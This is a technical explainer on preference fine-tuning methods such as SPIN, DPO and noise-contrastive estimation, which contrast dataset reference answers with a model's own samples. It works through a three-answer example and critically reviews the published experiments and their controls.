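# Preference fine-tuning that contrasts reference answers with a model's own outputs, and its noise-contrastive losses

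## Background: reference answers, contrasts and noise-contrastive estimation

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of language model training that uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Usually a person or another model reads both answers and picks the better one. A cheaper method skips this comparison and treats the reference answer, which the dataset already supplies for the prompt, as preferred. The rejected answer is an own sample, which is an answer generated by the model in training or an earlier version of it. SPIN, the best-known method of this type, contrasts reference answers with the model's own earlier answers.

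A model could also be trained simply to imitate the same reference answers, without generating any samples of its own. Generating samples takes computing time, so the contrast is worthwhile only if it teaches the model something that imitation does not. Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE), a statistical technique from 2010, gives the clearest account of what such a contrast can teach, and several recent methods take their loss (the quantity that training minimizes) directly from it.

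### Supervised fine-tuning

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word, given the text so far. The product of these probabilities along an answer y is the probability of the whole answer to the prompt x, p(y|x), and over all possible answers these probabilities sum to one. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of reference answers by minimising their average negative log-probability:

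−log p(y|x), with y a reference answer.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *SPACE* that SFT amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the references and the model. With enough data and a flexible enough model, SFT therefore ends exactly at the distribution from which the reference answers came. They also note that getting enough data can require a great deal of expensive annotation.

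SFT uses no rejected answers. In principle it doesn't need them, because raising the probability of a reference answer lowers the total probability of all other answers. But the loss on each example depends only on the probability of the reference answer, not on how the remaining probability is divided among the others. SFT therefore weakens a model's bad habits as a side effect of making reference answers more likely.

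Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C. The dataset's writers give them with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the current model with probabilities (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). The model produces A half as often as the writers do, B equally often, and C four times as often. With unlimited reference answers and training, SFT would bring the model to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). With one reference answer per prompt and enough passes over it, SFT would instead put all the probability on whichever answer the dataset happened to contain.

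### What stands on each side

The reference answer may come from a person writing from scratch, a person editing a model's draft, or a stronger model. These sources give the model quite different answers to imitate. An edited draft shares most of its words with the model's own output, while an answer written from scratch may share almost none.

A model's own samples differ mainly in when they were generated. Fresh samples come from the current model, while old ones come from the model as it was before training or at the start of an earlier round. As training goes on, the model may stop making the mistakes found in old samples.

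Pairing a reference answer with the model's own output gives different information from an ordinary preference pair. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline in which both answers come from the same model and people choose the one they prefer, so the label concerns quality. When the label depends on where the answers came from, it reflects every difference between the writer and the model, including not only accuracy but also length, layout, favourite words and spelling. These differences cannot be separated using the pair alone. The model's own answer may also be perfectly good, in which case the label "rejected" is correct about its origin but wrong about its quality.

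### The log-ratio score and DPO

Most of the losses in this field work with one quantity. Before training, the trainer sets aside a fixed copy of the model, the frozen model. The log-ratio score of an answer is

s(y) = log p(y|x) under the trained model − log p(y|x) under the frozen model.

Every score starts at zero. A score of 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, means the answer has become twice as likely as it was at the start.

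Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the loss

−log σ(β[s(chosen) − s(rejected)]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the problem of maximising a reward while staying close to the frozen model: the solution makes the reward equal to β times the log-ratio score plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels in the Bradley–Terry model of human choice, where only the difference between two rewards matters.

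The gradient of the loss raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Both changes are weighted by σ(β[s(rejected) − s(chosen)]), which is one half at the start and shrinks towards zero once the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weight, the model could degenerate. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, the probability of the chosen answer can fall during training if that of the rejected answer falls faster. This effect is known as likelihood displacement.

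DPO normally follows SFT. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model as the frozen model if there is one, and otherwise create the frozen model by running SFT on the preferred answers. A comparison between a contrast and imitation is therefore often between SFT followed by a contrast and SFT alone.

### Noise-contrastive estimation

Many statistical models make it easy to compute the relative probability of two outcomes, but turning relative probabilities into true ones requires a normalising constant, a sum or integral over all outcomes that is infeasible to compute. Maximum likelihood, the principle behind SFT, needs this constant. *Noise-contrastive estimation* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2010) gets around this problem by turning the estimation of a distribution into a classification task.

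The procedure, which they set out more fully in Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012), in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, begins with a set of real data points. For each of them one draws k samples from a second distribution, the noise. One then mixes the two sets and fits a classifier that estimates, for each item, the probability that it came from the data. The classifier has a prescribed form:

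P(data | y) = p_model(y) / (p_model(y) + k · p_noise(y)).

The model is the only adjustable part of this formula, so fitting the classifier fits the model. "Noise" here means samples from a known distribution, one we can draw from and use to compute the probability of any item. It does not refer to label errors, and the samples may be fluent, correct text.

In the three-answer example, the noise samples come from the current model, with one sample per reference answer (k = 1). Answer A has probability 0.6 under the reference distribution and 0.3 under the current model, so the best possible classifier assigns it a probability of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3) = 0.667 of being a reference answer.

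| Answer | References | Current model (noise) | Ideal classifier, k = 1 | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.667 | 0.693 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −1.386 |

The last column is the logarithm of the ratio of the reference probability to the noise probability. If the noise is the frozen model, this is the log-ratio score that the trained model would have if it matched the reference distribution. Multiplying each noise probability by the exponential of its score recovers the reference distribution. For example, 0.3 × e^0.693 = 0.6. With four noise samples per reference answer, the classifier's outputs drop to 0.333, 0.2 and 0.059, but the scores stay the same.

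Answer B gets a score of exactly one half, regardless of its quality, because the model already gives it as often as the writers do. It is equally likely to have come from either, so the ideal score leaves its probability unchanged.

Gutmann and Hyvärinen proved that, with unlimited data, the objective's only optimum is the true data distribution, provided the noise has nonzero probability wherever the data do. A language model gives almost any string some probability, so the condition holds in theory. It can still fail in practice in a finite training run, because a writer may give a reference answer that the model would not produce in a million attempts, so none of the model's samples come close to it.

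Their practical advice was to choose noise that is easy to sample, has a computable log-probability and resembles the data, and to use as much of it as computation allows. If the noise is too unlike the data, the classification is too easy and the model learns little about the data's structure. A frozen language model fits these criteria well. The noise need not match the data perfectly, and a perfect match may not be ideal. *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (2022) points out that matching noise to data has worked in practice, but that it is unclear whether doing so is statistically optimal.

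They also show that, for a model whose probabilities already sum to one, the error of NCE approaches that of maximum likelihood as k grows. If the noise equals the data distribution, the variance of the estimate is twice that of maximum likelihood at k = 1 and 1.1 times at k = 10. Language models are already normalised, so the original reason for NCE, an intractable constant, does not apply to them. In the large-sample theory, NCE can at best equal SFT, which is maximum likelihood training. Any advantage of the methods that follow over SFT must therefore come from conditions outside that theory, such as scarce data, an imperfect model or the way optimisation proceeds.

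### The binary form and the ranking form

NCE comes in two forms. The binary form, the one described so far, judges each answer alone as data or noise. Written with the log-ratio score, for one reference answer y and k own samples y′, its loss is

−log σ(s(y) − log k) − Σ log σ(log k − s(y′)).

The ranking form puts the reference answer into a group with its k noise samples and has the classifier pick it out:

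−log [ e^s(y) / (e^s(y) + Σ e^s(y′)) ].

With a single noise sample, the ranking form becomes −log σ(s(y) − s(y′)), which is the DPO loss with β = 1. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) make this connection explicit in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*. Suppose a pair in the example consists of A and C. The chance of drawing A as the reference and C as the model's own sample is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so A is the reference answer in eight out of nine such pairs. The ideal scores give the same figure, since σ(0.693 + 1.386) = 0.889. In the ninth pair, training raises C's score and lowers A's. The ideal scores depend on these reversed pairs appearing in the right proportion, so they are not errors in the data.

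*Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) compares the ranking and binary forms for models that predict an output from an input, as a language model predicts an answer from a prompt. In these models, each input has its own normalising constant. Ma and Collins proved that the ranking form converges to the right distribution even if these constants differ, for any k of at least one. The binary form has that guarantee only if all inputs share the same constant. In their counterexample, which has two inputs and two outputs, the true odds between the outputs for the first input are 1 to 3, but the binary form converges to odds of 3 to 7 as the data grows.

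The order was partly reversed in Ma and Collins's experiments on next-word prediction. They trained small, medium and large recurrent networks on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, and measured perplexity, an index of prediction error (lower is better). With 1,600 noise words per real word, the small network scored 104.8 with the binary form, 110.6 with the ranking form and 111.5 with maximum likelihood. The large network scored 75.9, 77.5 and 78.4 respectively. Ma and Collins took this as a sign that the networks were flexible enough to keep their constants nearly equal without help. When they added a penalty that encouraged equal constants, the ranking form beat the binary form on the medium and large networks, but not on the small one. The noise in these experiments was hundreds of single words at a time, drawn by frequency, which is very different from one or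 two whole answers written by a capable model.

For the log-ratio score, the theoretical objection to the binary form mostly disappears, because the trained and frozen models both give probabilities that sum to one, which makes the constant the same for every prompt. This holds for β = 1, but other values change the target, because the pairs determine β times the score. If β = 0.1, the ranking form needs score differences ten times as large as those in the table, and its optimum on the three-answer example gives A a probability of 99.9 per cent instead of 60. The binary form at β = 0.1 has ideal scores that no probability distribution can satisfy, so training stops at some compromise. DPO with a small β, applied to reference answers and the model's own samples, therefore exaggerates whatever distinguishes the references from the model instead of estimating the references' distribution.

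### Contrast and imitation at the first step

At the start of training, when every score is zero, the average gradients of the losses point in the same direction. In the example, the model computes its probabilities from three raw numbers, one each for A, B and C. The average SFT gradient raises A's number by 0.3, leaves B's unchanged and lowers C's by 0.3. For both forms of NCE with k = 1, the changes are 0.15, 0 and −0.15, and DPO multiplies these by β. The model's own samples contribute nothing to the average, because their upward and downward changes in log-probability cancel.

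*On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models* (2014) gives a more general version of this result. It builds on Gutmann and Hyvärinen's suggestion to fit a preliminary model to the data and use it as the noise, but it copies the current model as the new noise after every step. The expected gradient is then half the maximum-likelihood gradient throughout training, and a larger step size corrects for the half. The objective's value stays constant because the model is always indistinguishable from its copy.

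So contrasting reference answers with fresh samples from the model, drawn at its true probabilities, is equivalent to SFT on average, but adds sampling variance. In *On the connection between Noise-Contrastive Estimation and Contrastive Divergence*, Olmin, Lindqvist and colleagues (2024) similarly show that the ranking form is equivalent to maximum likelihood with a particular sampling approximation of the normalising constant.

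SFT and the contrast can differ once the trained model moves away from the frozen one. SFT gives each reference answer full weight however often the model has seen it. In the binary form with k = 1, the weight on a reference answer is σ(−s), which falls from one half to one third as the answer doubles in probability, while the weight on own samples of the same answer rises from one half to two thirds. At the ideal score for A, the two pushes balance exactly, because A appears as a reference 60 per cent of the time with weight one third and as an own sample 30 per cent of the time with weight two thirds. The contrast therefore limits how far it raises a reference answer's probability in a way that SFT does not, which could well be useful with few reference answers and many passes over them. This argument is only suggestive, because early stopping and a smaller step size also limit the increase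 and need no samples.

### Residual energy-based models for text

Setting human text against a language model's text with an NCE loss predates DPO by three years. Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, left the language model as it was and trained a second network to correct it. The corrected distribution is

P(y) ∝ P_LM(y) · e^(−E(y)),

where P_LM is the fixed language model and E, the energy, is a single number that the second network computes for a whole passage. The energy is "residual" because it has to capture only what the language model gets wrong. For training, Deng and colleagues took a 120-token opening from a news article or a novel and set the real next 40 tokens against continuations that the language model had generated. The loss was the binary form of NCE, with −E in the place that the log-ratio score occupies above. They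 credit earlier work on speech recognition, by Wang and Ou in 2018, with the same model form and training algorithm.

On news text the base model had a test perplexity of 17.57, and adding an energy network of the same design and size lowered the estimate to about 15.6. Deng and colleagues also ran two controls without any contrast. The first added a second network of that size but trained it by maximum likelihood, and reached 16.17. The second was a single language model with as many parameters as the two networks together. It reached 15.74, nearly the same as the contrastive system, and matched it on the novels (16.99 against about 17.0). The clear gains came from energy networks that read the passage in both directions, which an ordinary language model cannot do. The best, which started from a network trained on additional outside data, reached about 14.0. Human raters likewise preferred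 the corrected text to the base model's in 56 to 59 per cent of cases with a two-directional energy network, but in only 53 per cent with a one-directional one, a margin that chance could explain. Much of the benefit therefore came from the two-directional architecture, which the contrast made usable, and less from the contrast itself.

Generation also took a lot of computation. To produce one continuation, the system drew 10,000 from the language model and picked one according to their energies, so it could never write anything that the base model would not have written. Deng and colleagues describe another weakness. Because the loss is symmetric, the energy network can succeed by learning what either human or machine text is like, and machine text has the simpler structure. If the base model is poor, the network learns to detect trivial flaws, and the correction mostly discards the worst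 samples.

*Energy-Based Diffusion Language Models for Text Generation* (2024) still uses this recipe, training an energy function to tell real text from the output of a diffusion model, which produces text by gradually restoring corrupted tokens. The fine-tuning methods drop the second network. They use the log-ratio score as the classifier, so training the classifier changes the language model itself, and a single draw is enough to produce an answer. The binary loss is still symmetric, so the model may mainly learn to avoid the most conspicuous patterns in its earlier outputs.

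## SPIN: reference answers against the model's own earlier answers

Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN) repeatedly contrasts reference answers with the model's own samples. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, designed it for the common situation in which more SFT on the same data no longer helps a model, but its answers are still visibly worse than the dataset's. SPIN tries to improve the model further with the same dataset, without any preference labels.

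### One round, step by step

The trainer needs a model that has completed SFT and a set of prompts with reference answers. Each round then runs as follows.

1. Copy the current model and freeze the copy.
2. Have the frozen model generate one answer to every prompt. These are the own samples.
3. Pair each own sample with the reference answer to the same prompt, with the reference answer as the chosen side.
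4. Train the model on these pairs with the loss −log σ(β[s(reference) − s(own sample)]).
5. Make the trained model the current model and go back to step 1.

SPIN uses the DPO loss. It replaces the frozen model every round, which resets all scores to zero and the loss to log 2, or about 0.693.

Within a round, β controls how quickly DPO's weight on a pair, σ(−β × margin), falls as the margin between the two scores grows. At β = 0.1, a margin of 10 still leaves a weight of 0.27, a little over half the starting weight of 0.5, even though the reference answer's probability relative to the model's own sample has grown by a factor of about 22,000. At β = 5, a margin of 1 cuts the weight to 0.007. A 300-token answer reaches a margin of 10 if each token gains only about 0.03 in log-probability.

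Sampling adds fairly little to the running time. On a machine with eight A100 GPUs, Chen and colleagues needed 1.45 hours to generate 50,000 answers, then 4.32 hours to train in the first round and 8.64 hours in each later round, when the training set was twice as large. Four rounds took about 36 hours, of which sampling took just under six.

### Two players, one model

Chen and colleagues derive this loss from a game. The "main player" is a function f that scores each answer, and it should give reference answers high scores and own samples low ones. If f were trained simply to maximise the gap between its average scores on the two sides, it could improve forever by sending its scores for own samples towards minus infinity. Chen and colleagues therefore apply the logistic loss, −log σ(gap), which flattens out once the gap is large.

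The "opponent" is the language model that writes the own samples. Its goal is to write answers that f rates highly, without moving too far from its previous version. This is the problem behind DPO, with f as the reward, and its solution is

new(y) ∝ old(y) · e^(f(y)/β).

For an arbitrary f, the opponent's best reply could be a distribution that no language model of the given design can represent. Chen and colleagues avoid this by allowing only functions of the form f(y) = β · s(y), where s is the log-ratio score of some language model against the old one. Then e^(f/β) is the ratio of that model's probability to the old model's, the old model's probability cancels, and the opponent's best reply is the model that defines f. Training the main player therefore also produces the next opponent, so the second step of the game needs no computation.

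Chen and colleagues compare SPIN to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing against itself, but the comparison is loose. The rules of Go determine who wins, so each new game can reveal a better move than any in the record. SPIN always treats the reference answer as better than the model's own, and everything the model learns about good answers comes from the dataset. A later interpretation of SPIN as adversarial imitation learning fits the method better.

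The SPIN paper lists three differences from DPO: SPIN trains in repeated rounds by design, it needs only an SFT dataset, and it works with any convex, decreasing loss, such as the hinge or exponential loss. The experiments use the logistic loss, as DPO does, so in practice SPIN differs from DPO in where its pairs come from and in its repeated rounds.

### Where a round would end

For the logistic loss, Chen and colleagues prove a formula for the ideal result of a round. If the model is flexible enough and training reaches the lowest possible loss, then

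next(y) ∝ current(y) · (reference(y) / current(y))^(1/β).

The proof extends the earlier count of pairs of A and C to any two answers, y and y′. The pair appears with y as the reference answer and y′ as the model's own in proportion to reference(y) × current(y′), and with the roles swapped in proportion to reference(y′) × current(y). The logistic loss is lowest when β · (s(y) − s(y′)) equals the logarithm of the first product divided by the second. So β · s(y) equals log(reference(y)/current(y)) up to a constant, and dividing by β gives the ratio reference(y)/current(y) an exponent of 1/β.

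In the three-answer example, where the references have probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the current model (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), the formula gives these results:

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.364 | 0.317 | 0.320 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.787 | 0.197 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | about 10⁻⁹ |

With β = 1, a single round reaches the reference distribution. A larger β stops short of it, and a smaller one overshoots. The lowest possible loss is 0.556 in all four rows, so the loss does not show whether a round has overshot.

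According to the formula, each round multiplies the model's deviation from the references, measured in log-odds, by 1 − 1/β, so the idealised procedure settles on the reference distribution only if β is greater than 0.5. At β = 5 the factor is 0.8, and the model moves slowly towards the references. At β = 0.5 the factor is −1, so the second round takes the model from (0.787, 0.197, 0.016) back to exactly (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), and later rounds keep alternating between the two. At β = 0.1 the factor is −9, and the second round puts practically all the probability on C, the answer the dataset's writers give least often.

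Chen and colleagues infer from their formula that SPIN "naturally converges" to the reference distribution. This claim is too strong without that condition on β. They do note that a small β means large changes, and they recommend raising it as the model nears the references. According to the paper's appendix, they used a β of 0.1 for the first three rounds and 5.0 for the fourth.

Since the scores below rose over the first three rounds, real training cannot have followed the ideal update at β = 0.1. It made two passes over the data at a very small step size and stopped long before the minimum. The formula also assumes that every pair appears in both orders in the right proportion, but in the actual data each prompt has one reference answer and, in the first round, one sample from the model. With no pair in the opposite order to counter it, the loss on that single pair keeps falling as the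 margin grows. How far a round moves the model therefore depends mostly on the step size and the number of steps, which do not appear in the theorem.

A second theorem concerns when SPIN stops. If the model already matches the references, leaving it unchanged is optimal for every β. Each pair is then equally likely in either order, and because the loss is convex, any change that lowers the loss on one order raises it by at least as much on the other. If the model does not match the references, Chen and colleagues prove that for some choice of β, leaving it unchanged is not optimal. The theorem does not guarantee that the model will eventually match the references.

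At the start of a round, if the model's own answers are freshly sampled, SPIN and SFT push the model in the same direction on average. If SFT has fully converged, SPIN would therefore not push the model either, apart from sampling noise. If SPIN improves a model that SFT no longer improves, the improvement must come from later in the round, after the scores have moved away from zero, or SFT must have stopped improving benchmark results before it finished fitting the data.

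### The 2024 experiment

Chen and colleagues started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Hugging Face had produced this version by SFT on UltraChat200k, a set of 200,000 dialogues. Chen and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts from these dialogues and kept only the first exchange of each. Their main measure was the average score on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard: science questions (ARC), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), ambiguous pronouns (Winogrande), school mathematics (GSM8k), continuing a described scene (HellaSwag) and academic knowledge (MMLU).

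| Model | ARC | TruthfulQA | Winogrande | GSM8k | HellaSwag | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (SFT) | 60.41 | 43.73 | 74.19 | 26.76 | 82.85 | 60.92 | 58.14 |
| One more epoch of SFT | 57.76 | 44.39 | 75.77 | 25.85 | 81.69 | 57.89 | 57.23 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 63.40 | 49.18 | 72.69 | 35.10 | 84.38 | 60.03 | 60.80 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 65.19 | 55.17 | 72.30 | 35.78 | 84.96 | 59.34 | 62.12 |
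| SPIN, round 3 | 65.96 | 54.91 | 73.56 | 38.06 | 85.41 | 59.93 | 62.97 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 65.87 | 54.90 | 73.72 | 38.97 | 85.54 | 59.99 | 63.16 |
| DPO on GPT-4 preferences | 63.65 | 55.19 | 72.61 | 33.43 | 84.44 | 58.52 | 61.31 |
| SPIN, round 4, then DPO | 66.47 | 60.07 | 78.06 | 37.98 | 86.17 | 59.68 | 64.05 |

The average rose by five points. GSM8k and TruthfulQA accounted for more than three quarters of that gain, while scores on Winogrande and MMLU ended slightly lower than they started. On MT-Bench, where a strong language model grades answers in short conversations from 1 to 10, the score rose from 5.94 to 6.46, 6.65 and 6.78 over the first three rounds. Scores on smaller tests mostly improved too. Accuracy on a causal-judgement task rose from 56.15 to 59.36 per cent, but accuracy on a sports-knowledge task fell from 96.0 to 94.4 per cent.

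Training on general conversation is unlikely to teach a model new mathematical skills, so the jump on GSM8k probably comes more from how the model lays out and finishes its solutions than from better arithmetic. This is a guess, because Chen and colleagues did not analyse the errors.

The leaderboard gains shrank from 2.66 points in the first round to 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 in the next three, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the model was approaching a limit. But part of the shrinkage came from their training settings. They cut the peak learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value from the third round onwards and multiplied β by fifty in the fourth, and either change would reduce a round's effect even if the model still had plenty to learn.

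The SPIN paper's sample answers show some of what the model learned. Asked how commuters travel in Southampton, the SFT model gave exact percentages for cars, public transport, bikes and walking, with no source. The reference answer began with a disclaimer about lacking access to current data, then named buses. After training, the model opened with a similar disclaimer and left out the percentages. Asked about economic growth in Horsham, a town in southern England, the model after three rounds of training again opened with the disclaimer, but then forecast growth of 2.3 per cent a year and attributed the figure to a 2019 report. It had learned to give the disclaimer more reliably than to leave out specific figures.

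Spelling changed as well. In the reference answer about Horsham, the town's name is in lower case. The SFT model capitalised it, as in the question, but all three SPIN versions wrote it in lower case, and one turned it into "horsesham". Two or three examples prove little, but one would expect this side effect from a loss that rewards any difference between the dataset's answers and the model's, and benchmarks would not catch it.

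### The comparison with DPO

The DPO model in the table began from the same SFT model and trained on about 62,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset whose answers GPT-4 had evaluated. SPIN, which used no data beyond the SFT model's training data, was half a point behind the DPO model after one round and 0.8 points ahead after two.

The last row of the table shows that preference data can still help after SPIN. Running DPO on the preference pairs after four rounds of SPIN raised the average score by another 0.89 points. TruthfulQA rose by about five points and Winogrande by more than four, while GSM8k fell by one. The GPT-4 judgements evidently contained information that four rounds of contrast with reference answers had not supplied. SPIN therefore seems more like a stage that can come before training on preference data than a substitute for that data, and Chen and colleagues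 also propose using it this way.

### Who wrote the reference answers

OpenAI's ChatGPT wrote the reference answers in this experiment, although Chen and colleagues call them human-annotated throughout their paper and describe the main player as telling human answers from a model's. *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (2023) describes how two copies of ChatGPT produced the dialogues in *UltraChat*, the larger collection behind UltraChat200k. One copy acted as the user and the other answered. Chen and colleagues do mention, when describing the data, that the dialogues came from OpenAI's Turbo APIs.

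The theorems are unaffected, because they hold for any reference distribution. But a more capable commercial model wrote the preferred answer in every pair, so the experiment is a case of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. Its success is little evidence about learning from people. Yet the paper's abstract suggests that human-level performance is possible "without the need for expert opponents", and its introduction says that SPIN removes the need for an expert annotator such as a person or GPT-4.

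This also affects the comparison with DPO, because both models learned from OpenAI's systems, the SPIN model from ChatGPT's answers and the DPO model from GPT-4's judgements. SPIN still has the real advantage of needing no new data after SFT, but this does not show that a model can improve itself without help from a stronger one.

Using ChatGPT's answers as the reference may have made the task easier. Gutmann and Hyvärinen advised choosing noise that resembles the data, and a model trained on ChatGPT's dialogues writes answers far more like ChatGPT's than like a person's. If people had written the preferred answers, those answers would differ more from the model's own, and much of the difference would be in style. The 2024 experiment doesn't show how SPIN would behave in that case.

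### Was it the contrast?

The most important control in the table is one more epoch of SFT, which lowered the score by 0.9 points. Chen and colleagues also ran SFT on Mistral-7B for three epochs over all of UltraChat200k, and the second and third epochs added less than one per cent. By contrast, one epoch of SPIN on 14,000, 26,000 and 50,000 pairs gave clear improvements that grew with the number of pairs.

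So more SFT on the same dataset did not reproduce SPIN's improvement. But the SFT runs used the full dataset, while SPIN used only first exchanges, which are shorter and closer in form to single benchmark questions. SFT on exactly those 50,000 answers, with the same small steps, would have isolated the effect of the rejected answers. The controls are good evidence that the contrast helped, but they don't show how much of the five-point gain came from it.

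Chen and colleagues also tested whether repeated rounds are necessary by training on the first round's pairs for extra epochs. Most of the improvement came in the first two epochs, and the score never reached that of round 2. They conclude that a single round has a limit that only further rounds can exceed. However, a new round both supplies fresh samples, which reflect the model's current mistakes, and resets the frozen model, which returns all scores to zero and restores every pair to full weight. A run with old samples and a new frozen model would have separated these two effects.

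### Mixing samples from two rounds

From the second round on, the training set contained 100,000 pairs, 50,000 with answers newly sampled from the model and 50,000 with answers from the previous round. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) report this mixture in their experimental section, but their algorithm and theorems do not include it. The instructions for their official code describe the same mixture for the second and third rounds.

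With the mixture, the model's own samples no longer follow the frozen model's distribution, because half of them come from an older version, while the loss still measures scores against the latest version only. In the ideal update, the average of the two versions therefore replaces the current model in the denominator. Suppose that in the three-answer example the current model matches the references at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the previous version was at (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). The own samples then follow (0.45, 0.3, 0.25), and with β = 1 the next round ideally ends at (0.702, 0.263, 0.035). The model moves away from references it had matched perfectly, because C is still too frequent in the older samples and the loss pushes its probability below the reference value. Old samples can still be useful in a real run, because they continue to train the model against mistakes that might otherwise return.

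Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, noticed the mixture and tested how much depends on it. They trained gemma-2b, a Google model of about two billion parameters, on UltraChat200k, updating only a small set of added weights, and compared own samples from the latest version with an even mixture from the latest two. Both runs also included a slight pull towards the original model. The leaderboard averages were:

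| Own samples from | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 46.63 | 46.57 | 46.69 |
| Latest two versions | 46.65 | 47.19 | 47.60 |

The two procedures are identical in the first round, because the original model is the only version available. Their results still differ by 0.02 points in average score and 1.13 points on GSM8k, which gives a rough measure of chance variation. By the third round, the gaps are 0.91 points in average score and 3.11 points on GSM8k, well outside that range.

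Alami and colleagues gained next to nothing by repeating the procedure with samples from the latest version only. The SPIN paper's algorithm samples this way, but its reported results come from the mixture. A small model with few trainable weights may behave differently from a seven-billion-parameter model with all its weights trained, and Alami and colleagues ran no SFT control. Still, their result suggests that the success of the later rounds in the original experiment owed a good deal to the mixture, which the theory leaves out.

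### Other ways of steadying the rounds

The pull towards the original model is the main proposal of Alami and colleagues, who call their method α-SPIN. Ordinary SPIN penalises distance from the previous version. α-SPIN gives that penalty the weight α and adds a penalty for distance from the original model with the weight 1 − α. Mathematically this is the same as replacing the frozen model with a blend,

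frozen(y) ∝ previous(y)^α · original(y)^(1−α).

Alami and colleagues report that if α is below 0.8, the model stays so close to its starting point that its scores barely rise from round to round. They therefore present results only for α = 0.95, which differs little from plain SPIN. On MT-Bench, this setting appeared to do better than plain SPIN in the humanities and in science and technology, and about the same in mathematics, coding and extracting information. The evidence is weak because the charts show single runs without error estimates.

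They also tried drawing the model's own samples evenly from all its earlier versions, which game theorists call fictitious play. This modestly improved results in writing and in science and technology, but slightly worsened reasoning when combined with α-SPIN.

In α-SPIN, as in the official SPIN code, the model's own samples do not come from the distribution that serves as the frozen model. Making them match would require sampling from α-SPIN's blend of two models. This cannot be done token by token, because a blend of the models' probabilities for whole answers is not the product of blends at each token. In a third attempt, Alami and colleagues trained a separate sampler to approximate the blend, using a technique called GFlowNet fine-tuning, but performance fell from the second round on. They attribute the drop to the sampler's settings, so it remains unclear whether properly matching the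 samples to the frozen model would help.

### SPIN in place of SFT

The clearest comparison of contrast and imitation comes from a rerun of SPIN by engineers at NVIDIA. In *NeMo-Aligner*, which describes their software for fine-tuning large models, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) skipped SFT and applied SPIN directly to the base version of Mistral-7B. They ran one round with β = 0.1 and no mixing, on 50,000 randomly chosen examples from UltraChat200k. They describe the run as one pass over these examples, although 400 steps of 64 pairs would cover only about half of them.

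The resulting model scored 7.04 on MT-Bench. Shen and colleagues compared this with 6.64, the score Zephyr's developers reported for SFT on the same base model. A fairer comparison is with their own SFT run, which scored 6.77 after three passes over UltraChat and reduces the advantage to 0.27. Elsewhere they treat a difference of 0.11 on this benchmark as noise, so an advantage of 0.27 in a single run is encouraging but not conclusive. The result is also striking because SPIN used at most a quarter of the dataset, and its samples came from a model that had not yet learned to answer instructions. Those samples should have been too easy to distinguish from the reference answers for the model to learn much.

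Chen and colleagues claim that SPIN's results are comparable to DPO's on MT-Bench as well as on the leaderboard. But SPIN scored 6.78 on MT-Bench after three rounds, while the Zephyr developers' DPO model scored 7.34 and NVIDIA's version of it scored 7.60. The gains over their respective starting models are close, at 0.84 for SPIN and 0.70 for Zephyr's DPO. However, Chen and colleagues measured 5.94 for their SFT model, while the Zephyr developers measured 6.64 for a closely related one, so scores from different papers are an unreliable basis for ranking the methods.

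The original experiment is hard to repeat exactly. In April 2024 Chen and colleagues found that they had released the wrong datasets, and replaced them. The starting model on Hugging Face had also changed since their experiments, and they advise anyone using the new one to generate fresh answers, because the published model answers came from the old one. They add that scores vary with the version of the evaluation software, though they expect the trend to hold. In the public issue list for uclaml's code, one user reported a significant drop on GSM8k with the new starting model. This unverified report is weak evidence, but GSM8k was the benchmark that had risen most.

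### The ceiling

SPIN stops changing the model once it matches the references, so Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of references "imposes a ceiling" on what the model can achieve. In the ideal case, SFT would reach the same point, so SPIN's value is in getting closer to it with the data and training time available. As the model approaches the references, the two answers in each pair also become harder to tell apart, and the SPACE paper later argued that SPIN's loss degenerates at that point.

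The ceiling applies only at the resting point. With β = 0.1 the loss favours overshooting, so a model in mid-training could give the most characteristic reference answers more often than they appear in the dataset. If those answers are also the best ones, the model could beat the dataset's average quality. But the loss rewards whatever is characteristic of the reference answers, whether that is accuracy or a missing capital letter, regardless of which answers are better.

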